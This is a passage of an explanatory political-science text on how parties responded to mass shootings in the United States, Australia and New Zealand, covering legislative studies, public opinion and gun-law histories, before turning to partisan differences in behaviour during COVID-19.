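The 2022 act also changed who counts as a gun dealer. Before, people needed a federal license only if they sold guns mainly for "livelihood and profit". Now they need one if they repeatedly buy and resell guns "to predominantly earn a profit", and licensed dealers must run background checks. In 2024 the Biden administration issued a rule that interpreted this definition broadly, hoping to make thousands more sellers run checks. Such a rule doesn't need a vote in Congress, so a later administration can undo it without 60 votes in the Senate.

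Donald Trump ordered a review of federal gun policy soon after returning to office in 2025. By May, the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), which enforces federal gun laws, had dropped a "zero-tolerance" policy under which it had revoked more than 600 dealers' licenses. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump administration rolls back dozens of gun regulations* (2026) describes many other changes, including lawsuits against state limits on semiautomatic rifles and a proposal to let people mail handguns.

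On April 29, 2026, the ATF announced 34 new and proposed rules, one of which would repeal most of the 2024 dealer rule. Four days earlier, according to the authorities, an armed man had tried to storm the White House Correspondents' Association dinner and kill Trump. Gun control groups condemned the timing, as Durkin Richer (2026) reports in *Blanche, newly confirmed ATF head Cekada propose gun regulation rollbacks*, but the review behind the rules had begun more than a year before the attack.

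Another proposal would let more people with a history of mental illness own guns. In its own analysis, the ATF said the added risk could be minimal or extend to "potential mass casualty events". Robert Cekada, the agency's director, replied that the analysis was an honest attempt to list even remote possibilities. The White House accused the Biden administration of using regulations to bypass Congress, while the firearms industry's trade association said its members needed clear rules. Gun Owners of America, a gun-rights group, called the proposals "a mixed bag" because they did not go far enough.

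None of this repeals the 2022 act. The ATF explains in its *New Era of Reform Questions and Answers* that selling guns as a business without a license would still be a crime, because the statute bans it. The agency appealed a court ruling against the 2024 rule, although it agrees that the rule has serious problems. Knighton (2026), in *Cekada Explains ATF's Appeal of 'Engaged in the Business' Rule Decision*, quotes Cekada as wanting to keep some parts of the rule, such as the definitions of "purchase" and "sale".

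Republicans also used budget reconciliation, which avoids the filibuster, to weaken a gun safety rule that depended on a tax. A 1934 federal law taxed silencers and short-barreled rifles and required owners to register them. The tax and spending act of 2025 ended the tax on making and transferring them. In August 2026 a federal court in Texas held that parts of the registration law were unenforceable against the gun owners and businesses that had sued. The Justice Department chose not to appeal, and in October it extended the result to everyone.

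### What state legislatures do after a shooting

States pass far more gun laws than Congress. Luca and colleagues collected all 20,409 gun bills introduced in the 50 state legislatures from 1990 to 2014, of which 3,199 became law. They measured how the number of bills changed after a mass shooting in the affected state and compared this with the trend in other states. Since nobody can predict where a mass shooting will happen, any extra change in the affected state is probably an effect of the shooting. In the year after a mass shooting, legislators in the affected state introduced about 15 percent more gun bills, or 2.4 more in an average state.

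Luca and colleagues had two people who weren't told what the study was about read a summary of each new law and judge whether it tightened or loosened gun control. A mass shooting raised the number of laws loosening gun control by 115 percent in states with Republican legislatures, but had no significant effect on either kind of law in states with Democratic legislatures.

The two readers disagreed about 48 percent of the laws, and only 37 percent were usable for the finding on loosening laws. The estimates for tightening laws are imprecise, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. States under both parties passed more tightening laws after shootings that killed ten or more people, but that result comes from only 11 cases. Florida's 2018 law fits this pattern. The design also leaves out any response that all states shared, such as a national wave of bills after Sandy Hook.

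Many legislators respond to a shooting by loosening gun laws. They argue that police often arrive too late, that an armed person already at the scene can save lives, and that restrictions mainly disarm people who obey the law. After the Parkland shooting, Florida armed school staff other than classroom teachers, then extended the program to teachers in 2019. Chuck Brannan, a Republican state representative, said that it "allows the good guys to stop the bad". Texas expanded a similar program after a gunman killed ten people at Santa Fe High School in 2018. Counts of laws show that both parties can treat the same shooting as a reason to act, but they cannot show whether armed staff prevent deaths.

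Issue ownership is one possible explanation for the difference between the parties. Luca and colleagues suggest that Republicans "owned" the gun issue in these years because their voters were more likely to take political action on it. A shooting that put guns in the news therefore gave Republican legislatures a reason to pass laws those voters wanted.

### Whether legislators change their votes

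A legislature can pass more gun laws after a shooting without any member changing position. Chen and Kappelman (2026), in *Are Politicians Responsive to Mass Shootings?*, therefore examined how individual state legislators voted from 2011 to 2022. They began with about 15,000 gun bills that the Giffords Law Center, a gun control group, had classified as strengthening gun control, weakening it or doing neither. Because the group has a political interest, research assistants independently classified a sample of the bills, and they agreed with the group's classifications 73.5 percent of the time. Many of the disagreements concerned budget bills and minor clauses.

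Chen and Kappelman then used roll-call votes to give each of 14,585 legislators a yearly "Gun Issue Score". The method compares legislators in pairs, much as a chess rating compares players. If p is the probability that legislator i is more supportive of restrictions than legislator j, their scores λ satisfy

ln(p / (1 − p)) = λi − λj.

Two legislators with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of being the more supportive one. If one legislator's score is one point higher, that legislator's chance rises to 73 percent. To compare scores between years, Chen and Kappelman converted them to an existing scale of legislators' general ideology.

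Their test is a difference-in-differences comparison, which has the same form as the measure of polarization used for the parties:

(affected legislators' score after − before) − (other legislators' score after − before).

Chen and Kappelman compared legislators who had a mass shooting in their district with legislators who never had one. If affected legislators moved by 0.10 while the others moved by 0.08, the estimated effect would be 0.02. This estimate is valid only if both groups would have followed the same trend without the shootings. Chen and Kappelman found no sign that the groups had been diverging beforehand.

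Across 53 shootings and 90 affected legislators, the estimated effect on legislators' scores was 0.024, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.105 to 0.152. Scores typically vary by 0.73 between legislators, so this interval excludes all but fairly small average effects. Results were similar for Democrats and Republicans, for school shootings, for the deadliest attacks, and for legislators whose districts were within 100 miles of a shooting.

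John McKinney, the Republican leader in Connecticut's state senate, represented Newtown and helped negotiate the strict gun law that the state passed after Sandy Hook. His score moved about 1.4 points toward restrictions between 2011 and 2013, but nearly all of that movement took place in 2012, which Chen and Kappelman count as before the shooting because the shooting happened that December. They also found shifts this large among legislators whose districts had no shooting.

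Chen and Kappelman interviewed five California legislators whose districts had experienced mass shootings. One Democrat spoke of wanting to "use the moment" to give the victims' deaths meaning. A Republican claimed that party leaders had warned that each tweet about gun control would cost $1 million in extra spending to defend the seat. Chen and Kappelman could not confirm the threat, but they found that this legislator tweeted nothing about gun proposals for 181 days after the shooting. The five legislators' accounts suggest why votes stay the same, but they cannot represent legislators everywhere because they volunteered and came from the state with the widest party divide on guns.

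The two studies are compatible. A shooting can lead a Republican majority to introduce and pass bills that its members already favored, which increases the number of laws without changing legislators' relative positions. A shift by a whole legislature would also be hard to detect with Chen and Kappelman's design, which compares affected legislators with others. For example, when most Florida Republican legislators voted for restrictions in 2018, those from Parkland's area would not have stood out.

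### The dispute over public opinion

In *Mass Shootings and Public Support for Gun Control* (2019), Benjamin Newman and Todd Hartman combined large surveys with the locations of shootings. They found that people who lived closer to a mass shooting were more likely to favor stricter gun laws, whichever party they supported. If this is right, shootings raise support for stricter laws without widening the partisan gap, and unchanged public opinion might not explain why legislators fail to act.

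David Barney and Brian Schaffner reached a different conclusion from Newman and Hartman in *Reexamining the Effect of Mass Shootings on Public Support for Gun Control* (2019). They surveyed the same people repeatedly and found that Democrats near a shooting became more supportive of gun control while Republicans became less so. This method is stronger because people who live near shootings may already differ from others. But Newman and Hartman also found their effect in repeated surveys, so method does not fully explain the disagreement.

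In *Critical Events and Attitude Change* (2019), Jon Rogowski and Patrick Tucker used a national survey that questioned the same people before and after the Sandy Hook shooting. Support for gun control did not rise, and the parties did not move further apart. The study measured the national reaction to one event, not the effect of living nearby, so its results don't show which of the other two studies is right. They suggest that even a heavily covered shooting changes few minds nationally.

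In the fall of 2024, Anil Menon, Isabel Perera and Colleen Barry surveyed 3,000 American adults to test whether politicians' reactions to mass shootings affect support for gun measures. *Republican rhetoric on mass shootings does not change public opinion* (Dolan, 2026) describes the experiment. Four groups read about a fictional mass shooting, and a fifth read nothing. Three of the four groups also read that a Republican politician had offered condolences, blamed mental illness and violent criminals, or supported red flag laws. Support for six gun measures was statistically the same in every group, even among Republicans who had read about a Republican backing red flag laws.

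Zaller's account of how people take their opinions from party leaders allows for this apparent exception, because Americans have heard both parties' arguments about guns for decades and one sentence from an unnamed politician adds little. The experiment cannot show what would happen if Republican leaders spent years campaigning for red flag laws.

### Gun ownership as a political identity

For some Americans, owning a gun is part of their identity. Matthew Lacombe argues in *The Political Weaponization of Gun Owners* (2019) that the NRA spent decades building this identity. He compared editorials in the NRA's magazine, *American Rifleman*, with letters to newspapers from gun owners and their opponents. The magazine portrayed gun owners as law-abiding, patriotic citizens under threat from politicians and the press, and supporters of gun rights described themselves similarly in their letters.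 The NRA could then call on gun owners whenever a bill appeared to threaten them.

Gun ownership became a partisan identity as the NRA and the Republican Party grew closer from the 1970s onward. As a result, a proposal for background checks can sound like an accusation against gun owners, even to someone who would accept the checks. Shootings strengthen that impression because demands for new restrictions follow within hours. This helps explain why a Republican politician who supports a modest gun bill may appear to have changed sides.

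### Why popular background checks do not become law

Background checks for gun sales have divided senators along party lines far more than they have divided the public. In a 2022 Gallup poll, 92 percent of Americans favored checks for all gun sales, including 97 percent of Democrats and 90 percent of Republicans. When the Senate voted on a narrower measure in 2013, 91 percent of Democrats and their independent allies supported it, compared with 9 percent of Republicans.

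The 60-vote rule explains why 54 senators were not enough, but not why 41 Republicans opposed something their voters said they wanted. The strength of voters' feelings explains that better. Suppose 90 percent of a senator's voters favor a bill, but only 2 percent of those would change their vote over it. Supporting the bill gains the senator at most 1.8 percent of the electorate. If 30 percent of the other 10 percent would desert a senator who voted yes, the senator loses 3 percent, so opposing the bill is safer even though it is very popular.

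Luca and colleagues cite surveys in which supporters of gun rights were more likely than their opponents to write letters or donate money. They also cite an estimate that gun control groups had less than a tenth of the NRA's membership. In *Guns and Votes* (2014), Laurent Bouton and colleagues found that senators were more likely to vote for gun rights as their reelection approached. The effect appeared only among Democrats, perhaps because Republicans already voted that way throughout their terms. Republicans often face a greater threat in primaries, where the most committed gun owners make up a larger share of voters than in general elections.

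Polls also overstate support for any particular bill. A survey question about background checks mentions no penalties or paperwork and comes with no campaign against it. In 2016, Maine's voters rejected a ballot measure to require checks on most private gun sales, and Nevada's voters approved a similar one by less than one percentage point. Senators therefore have some reason to doubt that 90 percent of their voters would support an actual bill.

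## Gun laws after mass shootings in Australia and New Zealand

Australia in 1996 and New Zealand in 2019 each tightened their gun laws within weeks of a massacre, with the support of the country's main conservative party. Proposals for further restrictions have since divided the parties in both countries. Comparing these proposals with the earlier laws can help show what produced the original agreement.

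### Port Arthur and the National Firearms Agreement

On April 28, 1996, a gunman with semi-automatic rifles killed 35 people at Port Arthur, a tourist site and former prison colony in Tasmania. John Howard, leader of the center-right Liberal Party, had been prime minister for seven weeks. The Liberals governed in a lasting alliance, the Coalition, with the National Party, which represents farmers and country towns. Howard's government could ban gun imports, but the states controlled who could own a gun, so a national law needed their agreement.

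Police ministers from every state and territory met on May 10, 12 days after the shooting, and adopted what became the National Firearms Agreement. The Australasian Police Ministers' Council's *Special Firearms Meeting* (1996) lists only three permitted uses for automatic and semi-automatic long guns: military use, police or other government work, and licensed occupational shooting, such as killing feral animals. The council also decided that personal protection, the reason most American gun owners give, was not a valid reason to own a gun. It required license applicants to be at least 18, prove their identity and take safety training. It told New South Wales, Queensland and Tasmania to set up registers at once, so that every gun in the country would be on record.

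The ministers agreed to these rules 12 days after the shooting, but officials had already worked out the policy. Alpers (2017), in *Australian Gun Laws*, notes that the resolutions contained no major surprise because they adopted a decade of earlier recommendations. The shooting gave Howard the chance to push them through.

Owners handed in more than 650,000 guns, both legal and banned, according to the National Museum of Australia. The national government paid for the compensation by raising the income levy that funds public health insurance from 1.5 to 1.7 percent for one year.

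Many of the angriest gun owners lived in Coalition districts. Thousands of people rallied against the ban, and in June Howard addressed a hostile crowd in the country town of Sale wearing a bulletproof vest under his jacket. Tim Fischer, the National leader and deputy prime minister, defended the ban to rural audiences even though it was costing his party support.

Howard was politically secure enough to risk a conflict over the ban. The Coalition had just won 94 of the 148 seats in the lower house, and the next election was more than two years away. The Labor opposition backed the ban, so a revolt by National members could not have defeated it. Howard also threatened a referendum to give the national government power over guns if the states refused to agree. In June the heads of government agreed to carry out the May resolutions in full (PM Transcripts, 1996).

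In a 2013 article in *The New York Times*, Howard praised the Nationals' leaders and the premier of Queensland for supporting the ban even though it hurt them electorally. At Queensland's 1998 election, a new populist party, Pauline Hanson's One Nation, won 11 of 89 seats, and the National premier lost office. One Nation opposed the gun laws, but it also campaigned against immigration and free trade, so it is unclear how many of its votes came from angry gun owners.

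Researchers disagree about how many lives Australia's 1996 National Firearms Agreement saved. Simon Chapman, Philip Alpers and Michael Jones reported in 2016 that Australia had 13 shootings with five or more deaths in the 18 years before the ban and none in the 20 years after it. Gun deaths fell by about 3 percent a year before the ban and about 5 percent a year after it. But suicides and homicides by other methods also began to fall faster, so the three researchers did not attribute the change to the law. Andrew Leigh and Christine Neill found stronger evidence of an effect in 2010, when they showed that gun suicides fell most in the states where people handed in the most guns. Their result for homicide was less certain. Jeanine Baker and Samara McPhedran, who had ties to shooting organizations, found in 2007 that gun homicides had continued their earlier decline. They later pointed out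 that New Zealand, which still allowed semi-automatic rifles, had also gone more than a decade without a mass shooting. The Christchurch attack of 2019 weakened that comparison. On balance, the evidence of an effect is better for suicides than for homicides, and mass shootings are too rare to show conclusively whether the agreement prevented any.

### Christchurch and the 119–1 vote

On March 15, 2019, an Australian white supremacist killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. The gunman had bought semi-automatic rifles legally with an ordinary license and fitted them with large magazines. Six days later, Prime Minister Jacinda Ardern of the center-left Labour Party announced a ban on most semi-automatics.

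Parliament passed the ban on April 10 by 119 votes to 1. Ardern spoke that day of "an almost entirely united Parliament", according to Newshub's *PM Jacinda Ardern holds back tears in Parliament speech on gun reforms* (2019). More than 13,000 people and groups had sent submissions, but members had only eight days between the bill's first and final readings. Police Minister Stuart Nash, in *Arms Amendment Bill Third Reading*, called the schedule "punishing". David Seymour, then the only member from the libertarian party ACT, cast the only vote against it and objected to the haste.

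A New Zealand party normally casts all its members' votes as a block, so the 119 votes for the ban reflect the choices of a few party leaderships rather than 119 separate decisions. The most important choice was that of National, the main center-right party, which held 55 of the 120 seats and most of the rural districts. National was in opposition and could have defended farmers and hunters against the government, but it supported the ban.

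### New Zealand's second law and the rewrite of 2026

Labour's next bill affected every licensed owner, including those who had never owned a semi-automatic. It set up a national gun registry, which a judge had recommended in the 1990s, and declared that owning a gun was a privilege, according to Scoop's *A New Firearms System Focused On Safety*. National and ACT opposed the bill because they said it restricted lawful owners' rights too much and would cost them too much, according to The Hugo Group. A critic quoted by Scoop said that encouraging doctors to speak to police about patients' mental health would discourage gun owners from seeing doctors. The critic also wanted Parliament to wait for the royal commission's report on the attack, which was due a few weeks later.

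New Zealand First, a populist party in the governing coalition, delayed the bill to seek changes. The final version had wider exceptions for pest control, and the government promised to move licensing from the police to a separate agency. Parliament passed the law in June 2020. The three governing parties had 63 seats, so they did not need National's votes.

Gun owners who resented the law gained an advocate in Parliament that year when Nicole McKee, a former spokesperson for the Council of Licenced Firearms Owners, won a seat for ACT. After the 2023 election, National formed a coalition with ACT and New Zealand First, and McKee became the minister in charge of gun law. In the New Zealand Government's *Licenced firearm owners heard with improvements to Arms Bill* (2026), McKee says that the changes of 2019 and 2020 "treated licenced firearm owners as villains" and did nothing to reduce crime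 by people without licenses. A 2025 law eased the rules for shooting clubs and ranges. Speakers from Labour, the Greens and Te Pāti Māori, a party that represents Māori, opposed it, according to the New Zealand Deerstalkers' Association's *Clubs and Ranges Amendment Bill Passes Third Reading*.

On July 29, 2026, Parliament passed an act replacing New Zealand's entire 1983 gun law. This time the public had months to comment, and the SSAA, an Australian shooters' association, reports 8,500 submissions in *Brand New Firearm Legislation for New Zealand*. Most of the act took effect on September 23. The Ministry of Justice's *Parliament passes new firearms laws* (2026) describes a new licensing agency separate from the police, a committee to review refused or canceled licenses, and longer licenses for dealers with good records. The act also bars gang members from holding licenses and raises penalties.

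The rewrite left the ban on semi-automatics in place. McKee had wanted to let long-standing club members compete with restricted guns, but National rejected the idea, according to ACT. In a statement on the bill's first reading, the Labour Party (2025) called this a defeat for McKee and agreed to support the bill as far as the committee stage. Labour also insisted that licensing stay with the police, although its government had promised a separate agency in 2020. The parties therefore still agreed about the weapons used in Christchurch but disagreed about how closely to supervise other gun owners.

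A quick reversal of the new act looks unlikely. The three governing parties won 65 of 130 seats in the final count of the November 2026 election, one short of a majority. Daily Maverick's *New Zealand's ruling coalition falls short of majority in election final count* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Christopher Luxon needs the centrist Opportunity Party to stay in power. But Labour and its allies cannot form a government even with Opportunity's seven seats (MacManus, *The final 2026 election results are in, but who actually won?*, 2026).

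### Bondi Beach and the end of agreement in Australia

On December 14, 2025, two gunmen, identified by the authorities as a father and son, killed 15 people at a Jewish festival on Bondi Beach in Sydney. The father legally owned six guns, and intelligence agencies already knew of the son, according to The Star (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's Labor government proposed a national gun buyback, tighter background checks and import controls, and tougher laws against hate crimes.

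The attack could be described as a failure to control guns or extremism, and the parties disagreed about which to legislate on. The government first put both measures into one bill, then split it and won support from a different party for each half. The Nightly's *Hate crime laws and gun reforms expected to pass Federal Parliament* explains that the Greens supported the gun restrictions but opposed the hate-crime provisions. The Liberals opposed the gun restrictions but supported the hate-crime provisions after Labor dropped a clause against vilification and adopted several Liberal proposals. The Nationals also opposed the gun law but could not agree among themselves about the hate-crime bill. They formally abstained on it in the lower house, although a former party leader voted for it and two Queensland members of the Coalition voted against it.

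The House of Representatives passed the gun bill 96–45 on January 20, 2026 (The Standard, *Australia set to pass tougher gun control laws*). The Senate passed it that night with the Greens' support (Michael West Media, *Trigger pulled on gun buyback as laws pass parliament*, 2026). The Coalition argued that the law could unfairly target law-abiding owners. One opponent accused the government of "contempt" for a million gun owners, and Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke replied that under the full package the gunmen could not have legally held any guns (Newswav, *Australian parliament backs sweeping gun buyback and tighter licence laws*). Burke's claim depended partly on the states, because they issue the licenses.

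New South Wales, where the attack happened, limited most owners to four guns. Its buyback began on November 2, 2026, and could affect up to 274,000 guns and about 50,000 license holders, according to Xinhua's *Australia's NSW to launch gun buyback scheme after Bondi Beach attack* (2026). Owners receive between 450 and 1,000 Australian dollars for most guns. CNA's *Australia's capital to join gun buyback in response to Bondi Beach attack* (2026) reported that the small Australian Capital Territory agreed in August to join. In late October, more than ten months after the attack, New South Wales was still the only state that had signed up, according to The Queenslander's *Buyback bookings* (2026). In 1996, every state agreed to the new rules within seven weeks.

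Party loyalty explains only some of the states' reluctance, because Labor governed both Victoria and Western Australia. Money probably mattered as well, since the national government paid for compensation in 1996 but asked the states to share the cost in 2026. Western Australia had already run its own buyback and passed a law limiting the number of guns a person could own. That law had divided the parties before Bondi. The Nationals WA (2025) complained that the state government had consulted too little and that compulsory mental health checks discouraged owners from seeking help.

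The Coalition's leaders opposed new restrictions in 2026 but did not propose legalizing the guns that Howard had banned. The 1996 policy has therefore outlasted the agreement that produced it. The policy also aimed to create common rules across the country, but in November 2026 public health experts warned that a patchwork of state laws was putting people at risk, according to The Point's *Public health experts warn Australia's patchwork gun laws put communities at risk* (2026).

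### Explaining the contrast with the United States

Howard's 2013 article gave several reasons why gun control had been easier in Australia than in America, including a weaker gun lobby and the absence of a constitutional right to bear arms. Other common explanations are parliamentary government without a filibuster, a looser link between gun ownership and party, and the fact that Howard, who proposed the restrictions, was a conservative. All of these could have helped in 1996, but the parties' behavior changed a great deal over the next 30 years even though some of these factors hardly did.

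| Law | Proposed by | Main conservative party | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, 1996 | Liberal–National government | In favor | Every state agreed |
| New Zealand, 2019 | Labour-led government | In favor | Passed 119–1 |
| New Zealand, 2020 | Labour-led government | Against | Passed on the governing parties' votes |
| Australia, 2026 | Labor government | Against | Passed the lower house 96–45, but most states stayed out of the buyback |

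The lack of a filibuster made little difference in 1996 and 2019, when the bills had enough support to pass under almost any rule. It mattered far more once the parties divided. New Zealand's governing parties held 52.5 percent of the seats in 2020, about the same as the share of US senators who voted for background checks in 2013. In Australia in 2026, Labor and the Greens held 39 of the 76 Senate seats, but a 60 percent rule would have required 46 votes. These later splits strengthen the filibuster explanation but also show its limits, because state governments blocked much of the Australian buyback without a filibuster. Simple majority rule also made it easier for New Zealand's next government to rewrite the law.

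Neither country had a legal right to bear arms when its parties agreed on gun laws, and neither has created one since, so the absence of such a right cannot explain why agreement broke down. It may explain why the disagreement stayed narrow. New Zealand's National Party and Australia's Coalition complained about cost, haste and unfair treatment of licensed owners, but did not demand that people be free to carry guns for self-defense. In the United States, a senator can oppose even a background check by appealing to the Second Amendment, whether or not a court would strike the check down.

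New Zealand gives the clearest evidence about gun lobbies. ACT won less than 9 percent of the vote in 2023, but National needed its seats, and McKee, a former spokesperson for gun owners, became the minister who wrote the law. Proportional representation gave a small group with strong feelings some of the influence that committed gun owners have in Republican primaries. The lobby's rise fits the idea that its earlier weakness had made agreement easier. But the laws of 2019 and 2020 also contributed to that rise by giving owners a reason to organize. Even with McKee as minister, they could not win back semi-automatics for sport.

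Gun ownership has always had some link to party in Australia, where the National Party's own voters led the resistance to the 1996 gun laws. The link has since become more explicit. Coalition politicians now speak for "the million gun owners", and ACT tells New Zealand's owners that no other party can be trusted to defend them. This weakens the idea that a permanent difference in national culture separates these countries from the United States. The difference in the share of adults who own guns is more durable. A million owners are about one in 20 Australian adults, whereas nearly a third of American adults own a gun, so an Australian party risks fewer votes by offending gun owners.

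The position of the main conservative party fits the pattern best, but partly by definition, because a vote cannot be bipartisan if one of the two main parties opposes it. Gun registration is a better test. Australia's 1996 agreement required every gun to be registered, and a conservative government insisted on it. When a Labour government proposed a registry in New Zealand in 2020, National voted against it. The two countries differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that conservative politicians accept a broad restriction more readily from their own leader, as Florida's Republicans did from Rick Scott in 2018. They can also accept one from an opposing leader, as National did with Ardern's ban in 2019.

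Leaders' choices also depend on the political risk they face. When Howard acted in 1996, One Nation did not yet exist, and rural voters who disliked the ban had no large party to the right of the Coalition to support instead. By January 2026, One Nation was taking conservative voters from the Coalition in national polls, so Sussan Ley, the Liberal leader, would have taken a much greater risk than Howard by supporting Labor's gun law.

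## COVID-19 in the United States

COVID-19 reached the United States in January 2020 and had killed about 1.1 million Americans by May 2023. Neither party had a position on the virus when it arrived. Congress passed the first relief laws almost unanimously, but within weeks Democrats and Republicans were behaving differently, and by late 2021 they were dying at different rates in at least one large state.

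### Relief laws and a small rally

| Law | Senate | House | Signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First emergency funding | 96–1 | 415–2 | March 6, 2020 |
| Families First Coronavirus Response Act | 90–8 | 363–40 | March 18, 2020 |
| CARES Act | 96–0 | Voice vote | March 27, 2020 |
| Additional small-business and hospital aid | Voice vote | 388–5 | April 24, 2020 |
| Relief in the year-end spending act | 92–6 | 359–53 | December 27, 2020 |
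| American Rescue Plan Act | 50–49 | 220–211 | March 11, 2021 |

The $2.2 trillion CARES Act sent most adults up to $1,200, raised unemployment benefits by $600 a week and funded loans to small businesses. Its benefits went to voters of both parties, and few people blamed workers for losing their jobs in a pandemic. States and cities made most of the decisions about closing businesses and schools or requiring masks, so members of Congress could vote for relief without taking a side on those measures.

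Agreement on relief did not last. In May 2020, House Democrats passed a $3 trillion relief bill by 208–199, but the Senate never took it up. The parties compromised on about $900 billion in December. Three months later, Democrats controlled Congress and the presidency, and they used budget reconciliation to pass the American Rescue Plan with no Republican votes.

President Donald Trump gained little from the early unity. His approval in Gallup polls rose from 44 to 49 percent during March 2020, whereas George W. Bush's rose 35 points in September 2001. By mid-April, Trump's approval had fallen to 43 percent. Even at the peak, only about one Democrat in eight approved of him.

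### When the parties split

Politicians' messages diverged before Congress passed any relief. In *Elusive Consensus* (2020), Jon Green and colleagues studied about 30,000 tweets on the virus that members of Congress sent from mid-January to the end of March. They measured polarization by how accurately a computer model could identify the author's party from a tweet's text and date. Polarization peaked in mid-February and continued into March. Democrats tweeted about the virus more often and emphasized the threat to public health and workers, while Republicans emphasized China and businesses.

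Democratic politicians were therefore the first to raise the alarm in large numbers. But the measure detects differences in subject as well as disagreement, so a Democrat who wrote about sick pay and a Republican who wrote about travel from China did not necessarily disagree about the danger. Trump gave supporters a clearer elite cue on February 28, when he told a rally that Democrats' criticism of the government's response was "their new hoax".

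Democratic and Republican voters soon responded differently to the virus. In a mid-March Pew Research Center poll cited in The Economist's *Motion sickness*, 59 percent of Democrats and 33 percent of Republicans called it a major threat to Americans' health. For *Partisanship, health behavior, and policy attitudes in the early stages* (2021), Gadarian, Goodman and Pepinsky surveyed 3,000 Americans on March 20–23, as the first lockdowns began. They found consistent party differences in hand-washing, avoiding contact and support for government measures, and saw no sign that the crisis had brought the parties together.

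Surveys suggest that a partisan gap opened in March 2020 and widened from April because Republicans became less worried. The largest survey, reported in *How partisanship and public health concerns affect individuals' social mobility during COVID-19* (Clinton et al., 2020), collected more than 1.1 million responses between April and September 2020. According to Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt researchers discover strong correlation between partisanship and social mobility* (2020), Democrats and Republicans were similarly worried at first, but Republicans' worry began to fall in April while Democrats' stayed the same. By September, Republicans were taking part in nearly twice as many social activities a day as Democrats. Because the interviews began on April 4, they cannot rule out the differences that other surveys had found in March.

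That timing fits a change in what national leaders were saying. On April 3 Trump announced the government's new advice to wear masks, but said that it was voluntary and that he did not plan to follow it. On April 17 he urged supporters on Twitter to "liberate" three states with Democratic governors. Vanderbilt University also reports that party made the most difference among people who followed the news most, as Zaller's theory predicts when leaders send conflicting messages.

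Democrats and Republicans quickly split over reopening the economy. *Political Identity Over Personal Impact* cites an early May poll in which 92 percent of Democrats but only 35 percent of Republicans opposed reopening immediately. The parties also split over masks. In a Montana poll reported in *How Social Media Comments Inform the Promotion of Mask-Wearing*, 95 percent of Democrats supported a statewide mask order and 51 percent of Republicans opposed one. Eichengreen (2020), in *Individualism, Polarization and Recovery from the COVID-19 Crisis*, argues that once one party's leaders endorsed masks, the other party's supporters rejected them automatically. The Montana figures suggest that "automatically" is too strong, since nearly half of the Republicans did not oppose the order.

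### Separating party from place

Democrats had nonpolitical reasons to be more careful. More of them lived in dense cities, where the virus struck first, and under early stay-at-home orders. According to *The evolving roles of US political partisanship and social vulnerability*, urban counties that leaned Democratic suffered most in the first three months. By the winter of 2020–21, death rates in Republican-leaning counties with loose mask rules were up to three times those in Democratic-leaning counties. Studies of how party affected caution therefore have to compare people who faced similar risks and rules.

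Allcott, Boxell and colleagues (2020), in *Polarization and public health*, begin with a model of when people should behave differently. Each person keeps going out until the benefit of one more risky activity equals its expected cost:

u′(c) = βi × δ(V_S − V_I).

Here c is the amount of risky activity, and u′(c) is the benefit of slightly more of it. The chance of infection from that extra activity is βi, where β is the infectiousness of the disease and i is the share of people infected. The last term is the harm from infection, which is the difference between a person's prospects while healthy, V_S, and while infected, V_I, discounted by δ because the harm comes later.

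Under the equation, people have good reason to go out more if they cannot work from home, live where few people are infected, or are young enough to face little danger. If Republicans differed from Democrats only in these ways, it would be reasonable for them to go out more. But if similar people behave differently because they disagree about the risk, society loses more than it needs to for the same reduction in contact, because the cautious group gives up valuable activities while the other group continues with activities it could easily skip.

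To test for such a difference, Allcott and colleagues used location data from about 45 million mobile devices to count visits to shops, restaurants and other places from late January to mid-July 2020. They compared counties in the same state in the same week to remove the effect of statewide orders. They also controlled for local stay-at-home orders, cases, deaths, population density, the share of residents over 65, income, occupations and weather.

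Trump had won 41.3 percent of the 2016 vote in a county at the 10th percentile of Republican support and 80.7 percent in one at the 90th, a difference of 0.394. For the week of April 6, the estimated effect of Republican vote share on the logarithm of visits was 0.292, which implies a gap of

0.292 × 0.394 = 0.115,

or about 11.5 percent more visits in the more Republican county. In the week of May 11 the gap was 15.2 percent. The same controls left no such gap in 2019.

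Nearly everyone cut back on visits, and the partisan gap was small by comparison. Visits had fallen by 64 percent by early April, and the difference between the parties equaled only 6.5 percent of that drop. The April survey that accompanied the phone data also found a small gap. After controls, strong Democrats reported cutting their contact with others by 72 percent and strong Republicans by 68 percent.

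Other phone studies found gaps of similar size. *Partisan differences in physical distancing are linked to health outcomes* used data from about 15 million smartphones and found that between March and May 2020, there was 14 percent less distancing in counties that had voted for Trump. Party was more strongly associated with distancing than local cases, density, income, race or age were. In an analysis published by Good Authority, a political science site, controlling for education, density, age and race reduced the gap between Democratic and Republican counties only from 18 to 14 percentage points.

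Phone data record where people went but not how they vote, so a county's Democrats could in principle be the ones going out. Surveys identify each person's party but rely on honest answers about behavior. Because their weaknesses differ, the two methods' agreement is more convincing. Allcott and colleagues found party differences even among survey respondents in the same county. Party differences also remained when Gadarian, Goodman and Pepinsky divided demographic and geographic characteristics into categories instead of assuming, for instance, that each added year of age has the same effect.

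Clinton and colleagues found that party explained willingness to stay home better than local infections did, and that rising infections, hospitalizations or deaths did little to make Republicans go out less. They compared people within the same state and measured local danger each week by matching each respondent's zip code to a county and calculating the change in cases per 1,000 residents. For example, someone interviewed in Nashville in the week of April 4 lived in a county where cases per 1,000 residents had risen from 0.428 to 1.001, an increase of 0.573.

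The partisan gap did not close as people learned more about the disease. Fan, Orhun and Turjeman (2023), in *A tale of two pandemics*, combined phone data with 13,334 survey responses and found that it lasted for the ten months they studied, even among people at high risk of dying.

These studies compare supporters of different parties. There is much less evidence on whether polarization itself changed people's behavior. *Polarization and health-related behaviors and outcomes during the COVID-19 pandemic*, a systematic review, found only nine eligible studies, all of which collected data at a single point in time.

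### Whose advice people followed

Governors, rather than the president, decided when to close businesses and tell people to stay home. *The politics of pandemics* found that Democratic governors were more likely to issue stay-at-home orders and issued them sooner. But some Republican governors, including those of Ohio, Massachusetts and Maryland, acted early, so researchers could study what happens when a politician departs from the party's national message.

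*Political partisanship influences behavioral responses to governors' recommendations for COVID-19 prevention* (Grossman, Kim and colleagues, 2020) identifies the date on which each governor first encouraged residents on Twitter to stay home. By March 21, 16 Democratic and four Republican governors had done so. The researchers measured how long phones in 3,100 counties stayed at home each day in March, and compared the change after each governor's message with the change in counties whose governors had not yet posted one. They controlled for density, age, race, income, local cases, state deaths and official orders.

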